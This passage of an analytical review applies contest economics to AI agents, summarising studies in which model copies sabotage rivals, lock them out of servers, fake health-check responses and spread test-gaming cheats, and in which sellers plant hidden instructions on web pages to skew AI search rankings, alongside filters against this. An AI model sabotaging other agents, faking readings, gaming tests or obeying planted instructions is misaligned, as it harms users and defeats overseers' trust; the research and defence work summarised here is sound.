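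The same shot can also be attack or defence. When only one of twelve agents had a beam, that agent used it to keep the others out of a territory, which it harvested sustainably. A researcher could label a shot as defence if the target was entering an area that the shooter had been harvesting, but the boundary would be partly arbitrary. The dissipation ratio depends only on the sum of attack and defence, which is more reliable than either number alone. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of games for testing such agents, includes common-pool resource problems and measures of cooperative and competitive behaviour, so researchers could add these counts without building a new game.

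They would also need to count the computation that agents use to learn to fight. In hide-and-seek, the agents needed 34 hours of training and 31.7 billion simulated frames to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps away. A company that retrained its agents whenever a rival changed tactics would have to pay for a similar amount of training each time, and could spend more on training than its agents wasted in the contest.

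## Experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent can sabotage a rival without millions of steps of practice because its training text already explains how to stop another program, lock an account or write a convincing false report. Most experiments with such agents therefore test when they do these things and what makes them stop.

### Three agents and one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict over one program. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told three copies of the same model to rewrite the program in a new programming language, but gave each copy a different language. All three could change the server that held the program, and the program could end up in only one language. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, watching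 the agents for four hours each time.

All of the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other while protecting their own work. Agents shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the server and disguised their own programs as something harmless.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one agent gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution. The remaining runs were still unsettled after four hours. With Mythos 5, one of the newer Claude models, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or did not settle within four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

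Mythos 5 was less peaceful than the 98 percent figure suggests, because in some runs one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and negotiating. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can resort to force sooner. In many successful truces, the agents left notes apologising, removed their harmful programs and asked a human to decide.

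This differs from the contests in economic theory, where rivals understand each other's aims and fight because the prize is worth the effort. These agents mistook conflicting instructions for hostility, and many stopped fighting once they understood the mistake. Telling agents about each other at the start might therefore prevent much of the waste with almost no effort. It would not help Ruth and Owen, who already know what the other wants.

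The unsettled runs fit the concern that agents with a fixed allowance will fight until it runs out, regardless of how much they stand to gain. Anthropic's agents had four hours, and in dozens of runs with the two older models, they used all four without settling.

### False readings and a test that the agents chose

Some of the fighting was over signals such as the response to a health check, an automatic query used to find out whether a program is working and which program it is. One Opus 4.6 agent, whose language was Rust, planned to tamper with this response by making its program identify itself as the TypeScript version. The TypeScript agent's monitoring program would then mistake the Rust program for the TypeScript one and leave it alone.

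In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents created their own shared measurement. They agreed to test how well the program performed in each language and to let the winner keep the server. The Rust agent expected to win and looked for metrics that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents lost and accepted the result.

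Nobody falsified a reading in that test, so a search for tampering would have found nothing. But an accurate test could still have picked the wrong version if the server's owner cared more about maintainable code than speed. The losing agents also gave up what their users had asked for. Even so, a test that ends the conflict after an hour probably wastes less effort than three more hours of sabotage.

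How much harm a false reading does depends on the agent that receives it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent used reports from four scripted scouts to make a series of decisions, such as which of two routes to take. One scout lied at a rate that Anthropic varied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the liar by comparing them, but nobody had warned it that a scout might lie. Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85 percent of the time even when the scout lied often, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent.

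An agent that learns to distrust any report that contradicts the majority would do better against the lying scout, but worse when the facts favouring the right option are known to only one agent. Anthropic also tested groups of four agents on a choice of this kind, in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups of other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

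### Queues, floods and locks

Agents can also waste a shared resource without attacking anyone. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about 20,500 requests per accepted job.

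If sending more requests improves an agent's chance of a place, each request works like a ticket in Tullock's lottery, where contestants buy more tickets when they are cheaper. Sending a request from a background program uses almost no resources, so an agent can send an enormous number, and most of the burden falls on the system that answers them. The dissipation ratio, which counts what the agents spend, could be close to zero while the queue hardly moves. The actual loss depends on how many jobs the system could have accepted without the flood. The flood did little harm if the system had room for only 130 jobs, but destroyed most of the system's value if there was room for 1,000.

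The agents' similarity probably made the flood worse. In a group of people, some might have waited for the queue to clear, but Anthropic found that copies of one model tend to do the same thing in the same situation. In one software project, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their code branch the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all betrayed each other in the same round.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether models show consideration for each other. Two agents shared a pair of graphics processors until a fixed deadline. The queue took jobs in order of arrival, so repeated requests gained nothing. The first agent had already queued six 18-minute jobs and had just enough time to finish them. The second had six 3-minute jobs and could finish none of them unless the first gave way. Five models from different companies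 played both roles, in 500 runs.

With a deal, the two agents could have finished about 11 jobs instead of six, because cancelling one 18-minute job frees roughly enough time for all six short ones. On average, the first agent gave up 21.9 percent of its jobs, or 1.3 of the six.

Cassel and colleagues counted 273 attempts to cheat, 222 of them by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model cheated more often when it was the second agent, which would finish nothing if it simply waited.

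| What agents tried | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel, delay or change the other agent's jobs | 153 | All failed |
| Run a job outside the queue | 41 | None produced a result |
| Submit a job without requesting a processor | 6 | The queue rejected all of them |
| Send a fake system message telling the other agent to cancel its jobs | 10 | The other agent generally recognised the fake |

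The queue's permissions blocked all 153 attempts in the first row, because they let each agent change only its own jobs. In the theoretical model of attack and defence, a defender has to match each increase in attack with more effort, but a permission only takes effort to set up and then blocks repeated attempts without any more. In the turf war, by contrast, at least some agents had administrator rights on the shared server and could remove the others' access.

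The permissions did not stop an agent from changing its own jobs, for example by rewriting the code so that it no longer did the full task. Some of these altered jobs ran and counted as finished. To protect their measurement, Cassel and colleagues compared the results with a separate record of the queue, taken about every four seconds, and discarded 46 of the 500 runs. These included 18 of the 100 runs in which Gemini was the first agent, but only five or six for each of three other models. Because the discards were uneven, the remaining runs are no longer a fair sample for comparing how generous the models were.

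Locks of this kind suit records that have a single owner. Only Ruth needs to change the description of her lamp, so the marketplace can lock everyone else out of it. But strangers have to be able to add to her rating, and the marketplace cannot use permissions to separate honest strangers from those Owen has paid.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents also learn from what a shared record shows about others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, including a faulty one that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

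The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most. The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat that an audit had rejected after it was first accepted | 68% |
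| A teammate's cheat that the tests had accepted | 94% |

An accepted cheat seems to give other agents both a method and permission. Permission alone had a large effect in Vaid's experiment, where 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. The method matters too, since agents often copied cheats that were marked as rejected in the record.

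The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, so it protected the measurement almost perfectly. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. A reviewer that strict would presumably reject their work too. The record would stay accurate, but about a third of the agents would have wasted their effort.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid instructed one agent in each network to cheat. On the first problem, 11 percent of the other agents cheated in the round after that agent first cheated, and 30 percent did three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12 percent cheated after three rounds. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the cheating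 did not always persist.

Warnings are easy to issue, but they work best before anyone has accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, and 82 percent copied one that was recorded as accepted. So an operator who catches a cheat might do better to remove it from view than to leave it in the record and flag it. Hinnosaar also advises hiding wasteful efforts from later contestants, though for a different reason.

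Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments also made cheating unusually tempting, because honest code could never pass every test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and may therefore have underestimated the spread of cheating in some cases, because agents copied real cheats by other agents in 48 of 84 cases but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

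These agents worked in teams and had no prize to compete for, so their cheating was not a response to falling behind a rival. In a contest, an agent that saw a rival cheat successfully would have the same example to copy and also a reason to catch up.

### What a judge changes

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, added rivalry through the instructions they gave the models. Four models from different companies discussed a task over several rounds. In the ordinary version, they debated without added rivalry. In the competitive version, the researchers told them that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. In a third version, a separate model acted as a fair judge and commented on the quality of every proposal after each round.

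Ma and colleagues had another language model score the agents' statements for boasting, alarmist language, personal attacks and flattery, and they call the combined score over-competition. They also checked the agents' claims against search results or, for questions with a known answer, counted correct answers.

| Task | Score | Ordinary debate | Competitive debate | Competitive debate with a fair judge |
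|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| | Factual accuracy | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Open research questions | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| | Factual accuracy | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Questions with a known answer | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| | Correct answers | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Competition had the largest effect where no answer could be checked, as contest theory would suggest, since boasting helps more when the evaluator has little else to go on. The judge reduced over-competition in all three tasks but also halved the share of correct answers on the factual questions, which an operator tracking only over-competition would have missed. Ma and colleagues suspect that the judge's comments made the agents converge too early and discouraged the guesses that a hard search requires.

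Agents can also start trying to influence the judge. When Ma and colleagues used a judge that favoured certain agents regardless of their proposals, flattery increased sharply. When the agents judged each other by voting for the worst proposal, over-competition fell. But as the rounds went on, more of them criticised rivals to save themselves, like the students who undercounted each other's envelopes.

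The study measures the tone of the debates but not how much computation the agents used, and a boast may take no more computation than a useful sentence of the same length. Some debates drifted away from the task. Under competition, the share that drifted rose from 14.7 to 80.7 percent for persuasive essays but fell from 25.4 to 17.5 percent for research questions, so competition did not consistently distract the agents.

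### Do models overbid as people do?

People in laboratory contests overbid by a median of 72 percent. Nobody knows whether language models do the same. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reports that no published study had compared models with people in a Tullock contest or an all-pay auction.

Teo expects models to play close to equilibrium in famous games, because textbooks and papers contain the solutions and a model can reproduce them without working them out. Kitadai and colleagues, whose work Teo reviews, found that models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution of a bargaining game than people do. If this held in contests, models could waste much less effort than people, since the groups of nine people in Lim and colleagues' experiment spent more than three times the equilibrium amount. But Teo's argument applies only to games that the training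 text covers, and a model that recognises Tullock's lottery in a laboratory may not recognise it when agents compete over a server.

The closest comparison between models and people comes from ordinary auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports that people bid too much in these auctions, whereas most models that deviate from the best strategy bid too little. A model with extended reasoning bid almost exactly the equilibrium amount when bidders knew what the item was worth to them.

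All five models in that study also showed the "winner's curse", as people do. When an item is worth the same to everyone but each bidder has to guess its value, the winner is often the one who overestimated it most. The effect was stronger when the winner paid their own bid. So models can overpay when they misjudge a prize, even if they do not share the human taste for winning. However, losing bidders in these auctions pay nothing, so the results do not transfer directly to contests in which everyone pays.

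Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, study a game that is closer to a contest. Their agents bid for network capacity, and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. The payoffs follow the same formula as Tullock's lottery, except that agents divide the prize instead of drawing for it. When Yao and colleagues told agents running on Gemini Pro to maximise their profit in the current round only, the bids settled at the Nash equilibrium, so the agents did not overbid. However, the instructions included the profit formula, and people also overbid less when they share a prize.

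The agents bid much less when the game had ten rounds and the instructions explained the benefits of cooperating. With two agents and a prize of 2, the equilibrium bid is 0.5. In one run, the first agent cut its bid to 0.1 and the second to 0.2. The first agent then kept its bid at 0.1 to encourage its rival to match it.

| Bids | Share of the prize spent | First agent's profit | Second agent's profit |
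|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (equilibrium) | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 (as in the run) | 15% | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 (what the first agent hoped for) | 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 and 0.35 (the second agent's best reply) | 22% | 0.34 | 1.21 |

Such restraint is fragile because an agent that cares only about the current round would raise its bid to 0.35, as the last row shows. In the run, the prospect of later rounds held bids down, as it might for Ruth and Owen if they met every week. In another game that Yao and colleagues tested, cooperation faded as the last round approached.

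The result is less informative about how models behave without guidance, because the instructions told the agents to aim for low bids, to signal this by bidding well below the equilibrium, and to punish a rival who took advantage. Agents that knew the game had many rounds but did not receive this advice changed their behaviour only slowly, and their final behaviour depended on their random first moves. Cooperation also failed when agents could see only the total of all bids. This matters for rankings, where a seller sees rivals' positions but not what each one spends.

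Anthropic's agents needed less help to cooperate. Three to eight of them sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Such cooperation would make buyers pay more in Anthropic's market, but the same tendency could save resources in a contest over ratings, where buyers would also gain if sellers agreed not to fake reviews.

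### Spending a fixed budget well

Some games measure how well agents use a budget instead of how much they spend. In the Colonel Blotto game, two players each divide the same number of resources among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran Blotto tournaments in which more than 200 people divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. When the researchers added strategies from popular language models, people still took the top ten places.

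Unused trips are worth nothing, so overbidding can't be measured by the total number of trips used. Trips can still be wasted, because a player who sends 20 to a state loses all of them if the rival sends 21. Many of the best human entries sent exactly 21 trips to several states, just enough to beat anyone who chose the round number 20, and only a few trips elsewhere. The models' strategies were simpler and more stereotyped. Entries closed in November 2025, so newer models might do better.

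In *CATTLE TRADE*, Müller and Müller (2026) tested seven low-cost models and three simple hand-written programs in a card game with auctions, bluffing and limited money. Across 242 games, two of the three programs beat most of the models. In the typical game, the most efficient model scored 1.77 points per coin spent, and the least efficient scored 0.23. DeepSeek v3.2 once raised its own bid from 10 to 850 coins over 49 rounds while nobody bid against it. Müller and Müller caution that this could have been deliberate, since an auction ends only when everyone passes in the same round.

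The reported "overbidding" refers to bids of more money than a player has. The models made such bids in at most 1.2 percent of auctions, and the hand-written programs never did. This rate measures how often models fail to keep track of their money, not whether they spend more than a prize justifies. Even a reckless bid is largely a transfer within the group, because the coins mostly pass to other players.

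The computation that agents use to compete is lost, and Müller and Müller provide a rare measurement of it. The two best models were Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote about 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words) per decision, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which wrote about 80. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the most and came ninth out of ten players. Paying for longer reasoning would often not have improved an agent's rank.

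### Putting a price on the turf war

Anthropic reports how its turf wars ended and how long they took, but not how much computation the agents spent on fighting. Suppose three agents each need one hour to finish their own version of the program, and they reach a truce after two hours. Together they have spent three hours on building and three on sabotage, defence and negotiation. If each owner would have paid for up to four hours of an agent's work to get the preferred language, the dissipation ratio is 3/4, or 0.75. If the agents had fought until the four-hour limit, they would have spent nine hours on the conflict, and the ratio would be 2.25.

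Two of the three building hours are also lost, because only one version stays on the server. The conflicting instructions cause this loss, which would occur even if the agents never fought. Counting all wasted work would therefore overstate how much work the fighting wasted.

Agents also get in each other's way when they share a goal. When Anthropic asked teams of 80 agents to build a computer game, the teams running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, respectively, but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. To separate time lost to accidental conflicts from time lost to rivalry, a researcher could give three agents the same target language on the same server and compare the hours they lose with those lost in the turf war.

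Even a precise ratio for the turf war would not show how often such conflicts happen. Anthropic modelled the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but it gave the agents incompatible goals in every run. Sellers who try to manipulate AI search results choose their own goals and can decide that competing is not worthwhile.

The agents in each run were also copies of one model, while competing companies will often use different models. Mixing models could make conflicts easier or harder to settle. In the experiment with the two processors, agents gave up 16 percent of their jobs to a copy of their own model and 23 percent to other models, a difference that could be due to chance. But a truce in the turf war requires all three agents to agree, so one Sonnet 4.6 agent that kept fighting could prevent a truce even if two Mythos 5 agents tried to stop.

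## Tests of sellers who manipulate AI search rankings

Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant which desk lamp to buy. The assistant searches the web, and a language model reads the pages it finds, including Ruth's and Owen's, and recommends a lamp or two. The recommendation is a shared measurement because both sellers' income depends on it. It is based partly on text the sellers write, so Owen can tamper with it by editing his page.

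Researchers call such editing generative engine optimization (GEO). Some of it gives shoppers better advice, as when Owen adds his lamp's true brightness. It becomes tampering when he invents an expert or adds an instruction visible only to the language model. Because the model reads all the pages together, a sentence on Owen's page can lower the ranking of Ruth's lamp as well as raise his own.

Microsoft's *Manipulating AI memory for profit* describes more than 50 hidden instructions that 31 companies in 14 industries put behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, hoping that a visitor's assistant would remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. According to *Toolflation* (2026), AI agents selling on their owners' behalf took up generative engine optimization (GEO) without being told to and distorted tool markets.

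### Four listings and a growing number of manipulators

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr first tested what happens when several sellers manipulate the same AI search engine. They built 50 web pages for invented products and news sites, and put text addressed to the language model on some of them. They then asked two AI search engines, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, for recommendations.

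Manipulation worked well when only one seller used it. Bing recommended an invented camera 34.0 percent of the time without manipulation and 59.4 percent with it, compared with 57.9 percent for real cameras from established brands. In another test, Bing always recommended both of two invented cameras when neither page manipulated it. When one page did, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. The camera's share of the recommendations rose from half to about 71 percent, only because Bing recommended the other one less often.

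The researchers then had four listings compete and raised the number of manipulators from zero to four. In the 2025 version of the paper, Nestaas and colleagues label the graph of the results with the numbers below but do not define them. Each number appears to be the change in a seller's own recommendation rate when it joins the rivals already manipulating.

| Rivals already manipulating | Bing Copilot | Claude 3 Opus, through Perplexity |
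|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| 1 | +0.32 | +0.17 |
| 2 | +0.28 | −0.07 |
| 3 | −0.16 | −0.99 |

On Bing, a lone manipulator gains nothing directly but pushes its rivals down. One of those rivals can then gain 32 percentage points by manipulating too, and the next can gain 28. Once all four sellers manipulate, Bing recommends each of them less often than when none did. Nestaas and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma and conclude that an honest seller always has a reason to do the same.

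If this reading of the numbers is right, they support a weaker conclusion. On Bing, the last honest seller would lose 16 points by manipulating too, so three manipulators and one honest seller would be a Nash equilibrium. With Claude, two manipulators and two honest sellers would be an equilibrium, as would four honest sellers. The dilemma is stricter if sellers care only about beating their rivals, since manipulators did better than the honest sellers they competed against.

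Somebody always wins the $1,000 in Tullock's lottery, but when several sellers try to manipulate an AI's recommendation, it may recommend none of them. Claude often refused to recommend anything when it found several manipulative pages. The recommendation can also go to a service that didn't manipulate. In a test with news services, Claude 3 Opus normally chose a neutral service that collected news from many sources. A single manipulator could displace it, but when several tried, Claude chose the neutral service again or chose none.

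Manipulative text can also appear on a page that has no visible link to the seller it helps. This worked at most 25 percent of the time on Bing, compared with 95 to 100 percent for text on the seller's own page. But in 80 percent of the successful cases, Bing's answer did not mention the page responsible, so an investigator would have little to trace.

In these tests, the model already had the manipulative pages to read, because most of the questions named the researchers' own website. A real seller's page would first have to appear in the search results. This may not be very hard, since Bing Copilot read at least one page from outside the top ten in half of the ordinary searches that Nestaas and colleagues examined. Microsoft has since changed Bing to resist the attacks.

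*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that such experiments do not establish an equilibrium on the real web. It recommends testing each method when 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of pages use it, because a method that helps one seller may stop helping once everyone uses it.

### Which methods survive detection

In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 methods on 729 listings, using four language models as rankers. They edited one listing at a time, so the results show what a seller gains while its rivals do nothing. The table converts some of the gains on the main ranker into places in a list of ten. It also shows how much of each gain remains if the platform restores the original text of every listing that a filter flags. One filter is a language model that judges whether the text is meant to influence a ranking, and the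 other looks for promotional words.

| Method | No filter | AI judge | Word filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text tuned on the ranker's internal workings (best result) | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trial and error against the ranker, smaller helper model | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Trial and error against the ranker, larger helper model | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Rewrite that combines several styles | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
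| Rewrite with added quotations | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The methods that used the ranker's internal workings were the least effective. They tuned their text under one set of ranking instructions, and the text did not carry over to the different instructions used in the test. Trial and error worked best because it used the actual ranking system. It moved 24 percent of listings to first place.

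Each filter alone also flagged 6 percent of the original listings, and the two together flagged 10 percent. Even with filters this strict, the best method kept almost half of its gain. None of the methods had been designed to get past the AI judge, so a seller who could test text against it might keep more of the gain.

The size of these gains is uncertain. When Nimase and colleagues scored the same manipulated texts with a different evaluation program, the average gain changed from 0.05 to 0.25 of the maximum possible climb. The four rankers were small models or models from 2024, and newer ones may give different results. The order of the methods was more stable and was similar across all four rankers.

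### What a filter costs honest sellers

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter designed to spare honest sellers. A language model scores each listing for five persuasion techniques, such as stacked endorsements, false urgency and attacks on named competitors. Two simpler checks test for unnatural text and exaggerated relevance. The platform moves flagged listings to the bottom and records the reason, so a seller can appeal.

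The main test used 1,152 manipulated listings and web pages. Half contained a fake step-by-step analysis that ended by choosing the product, and half fake customer testimonials. Without a defence, 57 percent reached the top three, compared with 17 percent before manipulation. The filter caught 90 percent of the fake analyses and 96 percent of the testimonials, and 7 percent of the manipulated texts still reached the top three.

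It also flagged 1.2 percent of honest texts. That would be 12,000 listings in a marketplace with a million honest ones. The alternatives harmed more honest sellers. On a smaller set of searches, Yu and colleagues compared the filter with two defences that alter every listing:

| Defence | Successful manipulations blocked | Honest listings pushed out of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite every listing in neutral language | 98 of 105 | 4.0% |
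| Cut every description to 500 characters | 104 of 105 | 4.5% |
| SCI-Defense | 104 of 105 | 0.6% |

The filter is much weaker against text that contains no argument. It caught less than 1 percent of listings that named every possible user and use for a product, although this text improved the product's rank in 17.5 percent of searches. It caught only half of the fake analyses on informational web pages, where they sounded less like sales talk.

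Yu and colleagues used the same language model to write the manipulative text, rank the listings and judge them, so the judging may have been unusually easy. A second judge model from the same company gave similar results. TopCited.ai, one of the paper's listed affiliations, uses the filter commercially, so an independent test would be valuable.

The AI judge in GEO-BENCH flagged 74 percent of listings with made-up statistics, while SCI-Defense flagged 3 percent. The two judges check for different things, and SCI-Defense allows far fewer false alarms. Both missed most listings with a confident tone, flagging 10 and 2 percent respectively. If platforms adopted filters like these, sellers would probably switch from fake testimonials to a confident tone.

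### Would a lower success rate stop the fighting?

Sellers who compete repeatedly might leave the ranking alone for fear of retaliation. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, works out when such a truce can last. Two sellers share a market worth 1 in each period. A manipulation costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, they share a market that is worth only β, because the recommendations have become less useful. A seller then earns:

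- 1/2 if neither manipulates
- 1/2 + p/2 − c if it manipulates alone
- 1/2 − p/2 if only the rival manipulates
- 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c if both manipulate

Suppose two sellers, Ruth and Owen, compete each week for a market worth $1,000. Manipulating the rankings costs $20 and works 90 percent of the time, but if both sellers succeed, the market shrinks to $400.

| | Ruth is honest | Ruth manipulates |
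|---|---|---|
| Owen is honest | $500 each | Owen $50, Ruth $930 |
| Owen manipulates | Owen $930, Ruth $50 | $237 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. When both sellers manipulate, they spend $40 and lose another $486 on average because the market shrinks. The dissipation ratio is only 0.04, although more than half of the prize is lost.

Now suppose they agree to a truce. If either breaks it, both will manipulate every week from then on. They value a dollar next week at 60 cents today, perhaps because they may not meet again. A platform then improves its defences, which lowers the success rate for both.

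| Success rate | Total gain from breaking the truce | Market value lost per week if both manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $36 | $486 |
| 70% | $80 | $294 |
| 56% | $89 | $188 |
| 30% | $60 | $54 |
| 10% | −$5 | $6 |

The better defence makes breaking the truce more attractive until the success rate falls to about 56 percent. Owen gains less in the first week, but he also loses less in the fighting that follows, because the shared loss depends on both manipulations succeeding and so falls with the square of the success rate. The truce becomes worth keeping only when the rate is below about 11 percent.

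Hu goes further and argues that a cap on the success rate can be futile. If sellers can choose any rate up to the cap and 56 percent suits them best, a cap of 80 percent changes nothing. But this assumes that if Owen chooses a weaker manipulation, Ruth will retaliate with an equally weak one. Hu's formulas for sellers with different success rates show that, at a fixed cost, Owen always earns more by raising his rate, whatever Ruth's is. Each seller would therefore go as high as the cap allows. A cap of 56 percent would then do harm in this example, because it would raise the gain from breaking the truce from $36 to $89. If stronger manipulation costs more, sellers may stop below the cap, and a cap above that point would have no effect, as Hu argues.

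The problem also depends on how sellers retaliate. If Ruth answers each manipulation with a single one of her own, a lower success rate always makes the truce easier to keep. A truce also requires sellers to notice each other's manipulation. Hu assumes they can, but that is doubtful when the text is hidden or there are hundreds of sellers. Without a truce, a lower success rate reduces the damage, as the last column shows.

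Raising the cost of manipulation is safer because it makes a truce easier to keep under either kind of retaliation. In the example with a 90 percent success rate, raising it from $20 to about $35 a week would be enough.

### Rewarding facts that a platform can check

Filters and caps give Owen no reason to write a better page. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, simulated a supplier and a platform that keep adapting to each other. An automated GEO tool rewrote documents to win more citations in AI answers, and the platform warned its language model about suspicious patterns. Over five rounds, the documents filled up with unsupported claims, the answers became less useful and the warning lost most of its effect.

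Xu and colleagues call the end of this process an inert outcome, where further changes by either side achieve little. They argue that this happens because good pages and manipulated pages often look alike. Both may have clear headings and specific figures, so penalizing these features also hurts good pages. In their model, the platform's best penalty weakens as this overlap grows and eventually reaches zero. Suppliers then risk little by manipulating their pages, and real improvements bring them little benefit.

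Their mechanism adds a reward for facts that the old version of a page supports and the new version makes easier to find. The platform counts these facts by comparing the two versions. For a pair of earbuds, they might include battery life, weight and sweat resistance, but a claim like "industry-leading" would not count. The platform subtracts the reward, up to a limit, from the page's suspicion score, and places pages with lower scores earlier in the text that its model reads.

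The table shows the results for shopping questions with the main model. The first column is the percentage by which the defence cut the manipulated pages' visibility. The second compares their final visibility with their visibility before any manipulation.

| Defence | Cut in manipulated visibility | Change from original visibility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the model | 2.7 | −2.0 | 0.7 |
| Remove suspicious pages | 50.2 | −50.8 | −0.6 |
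| Delete suspicious phrases | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Reward checkable facts | 14.4 | 2.2 | 16.6 |

Xu and colleagues use the sum as their main result. Across three question sets and three models, the reward beat the best alternative by an average of 12.1 points.

However, the sum is a poor measure of success. Suppose a page's visibility is 100 before manipulation and 120 after. A defence that brings it back to 100 scores 16.7 + 0, but no defence scores 0 + 20. The averages in the table also imply that, without a defence, the rewrites made under the reward would have raised visibility by about 19 percent, while those made under the other defences would have raised it by less than 1 percent. The other defences therefore had almost nothing to remove and could not have scored well. The larger effect of the rewrites made under the reward may count in the reward's favour, if pages with more checkable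 facts attract more citations.

Direct ratings of quality are better evidence, and they show a smaller benefit. Language models rated the rewritten documents at 0.76 out of 1 with the reward and 0.72 to 0.74 with the other defences. The final answers scored 0.52 with the reward and 0.51 to 0.52 without it.

The reward did not work without the penalty, because suppliers collected the credit and kept manipulating. When Xu and colleagues told the supplier the rule, the reward's score fell but stayed well above the warning's. Checking facts against an outside page was less safe, because a supplier could create that page itself, and many invented claims then passed.

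Checking a page against its old version avoids this trick but shows only that the two versions agree. Owen could publish a false brightness figure, wait, and later earn credit for making it more prominent. A new seller with an honest page would earn no credit at first, because there would be no old version to compare it with.

The mechanism could reduce waste even if sellers spent as much as before, because making true facts easier to find helps shoppers choose, which the padding in signal jamming does not do.

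### Spending and losses outside the laboratory

None of these studies measures what real sellers spend. Hu roughly estimates the cost of an attack by dividing the $15, $50 and $450 that another research team spent on its experiments by an assumed profit of $1,000 to $100,000. The result is between 0.00015 and 0.45 of the profit, a range too wide to show whether the waste is trivial or serious. Those sums also covered whole experiments rather than one seller's campaign.

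GEO-BENCH suggests that a single attempt to manipulate a ranking is cheap. The trial-and-error method used about 300 hours on graphics processors for 729 listings, or roughly 25 minutes each, which would cost less than a dollar at an assumed $2 an hour. But a seller might also pay an agency, watch competitors and start again whenever the platform changes its model, and a thousand sellers might do this for the same group of searches.

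The platform could use more computation than the attacker because it has to defend every search. SCI-Defense reads all ten listings each time, while the attacker's trial-and-error method has to rank the list about 74 times and then stops. After about 74 searches, the platform has read as many listings as the attacker, unless it stores its earlier judgements.

Buyers' losses are just as uncertain. The experiments count recommendations and citations but don't record what anyone bought or whether it was any good. A platform could estimate these losses by giving a random half of its shoppers rankings based only on specifications it had checked, and the other half rankings based on the sellers' own text. It could then compare returns and complaints. To calculate a dissipation ratio as well, it would need to know how much sellers spend on GEO and how much extra profit a recommendation brings them.

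## Email spam, its filters, and machine-written job applications

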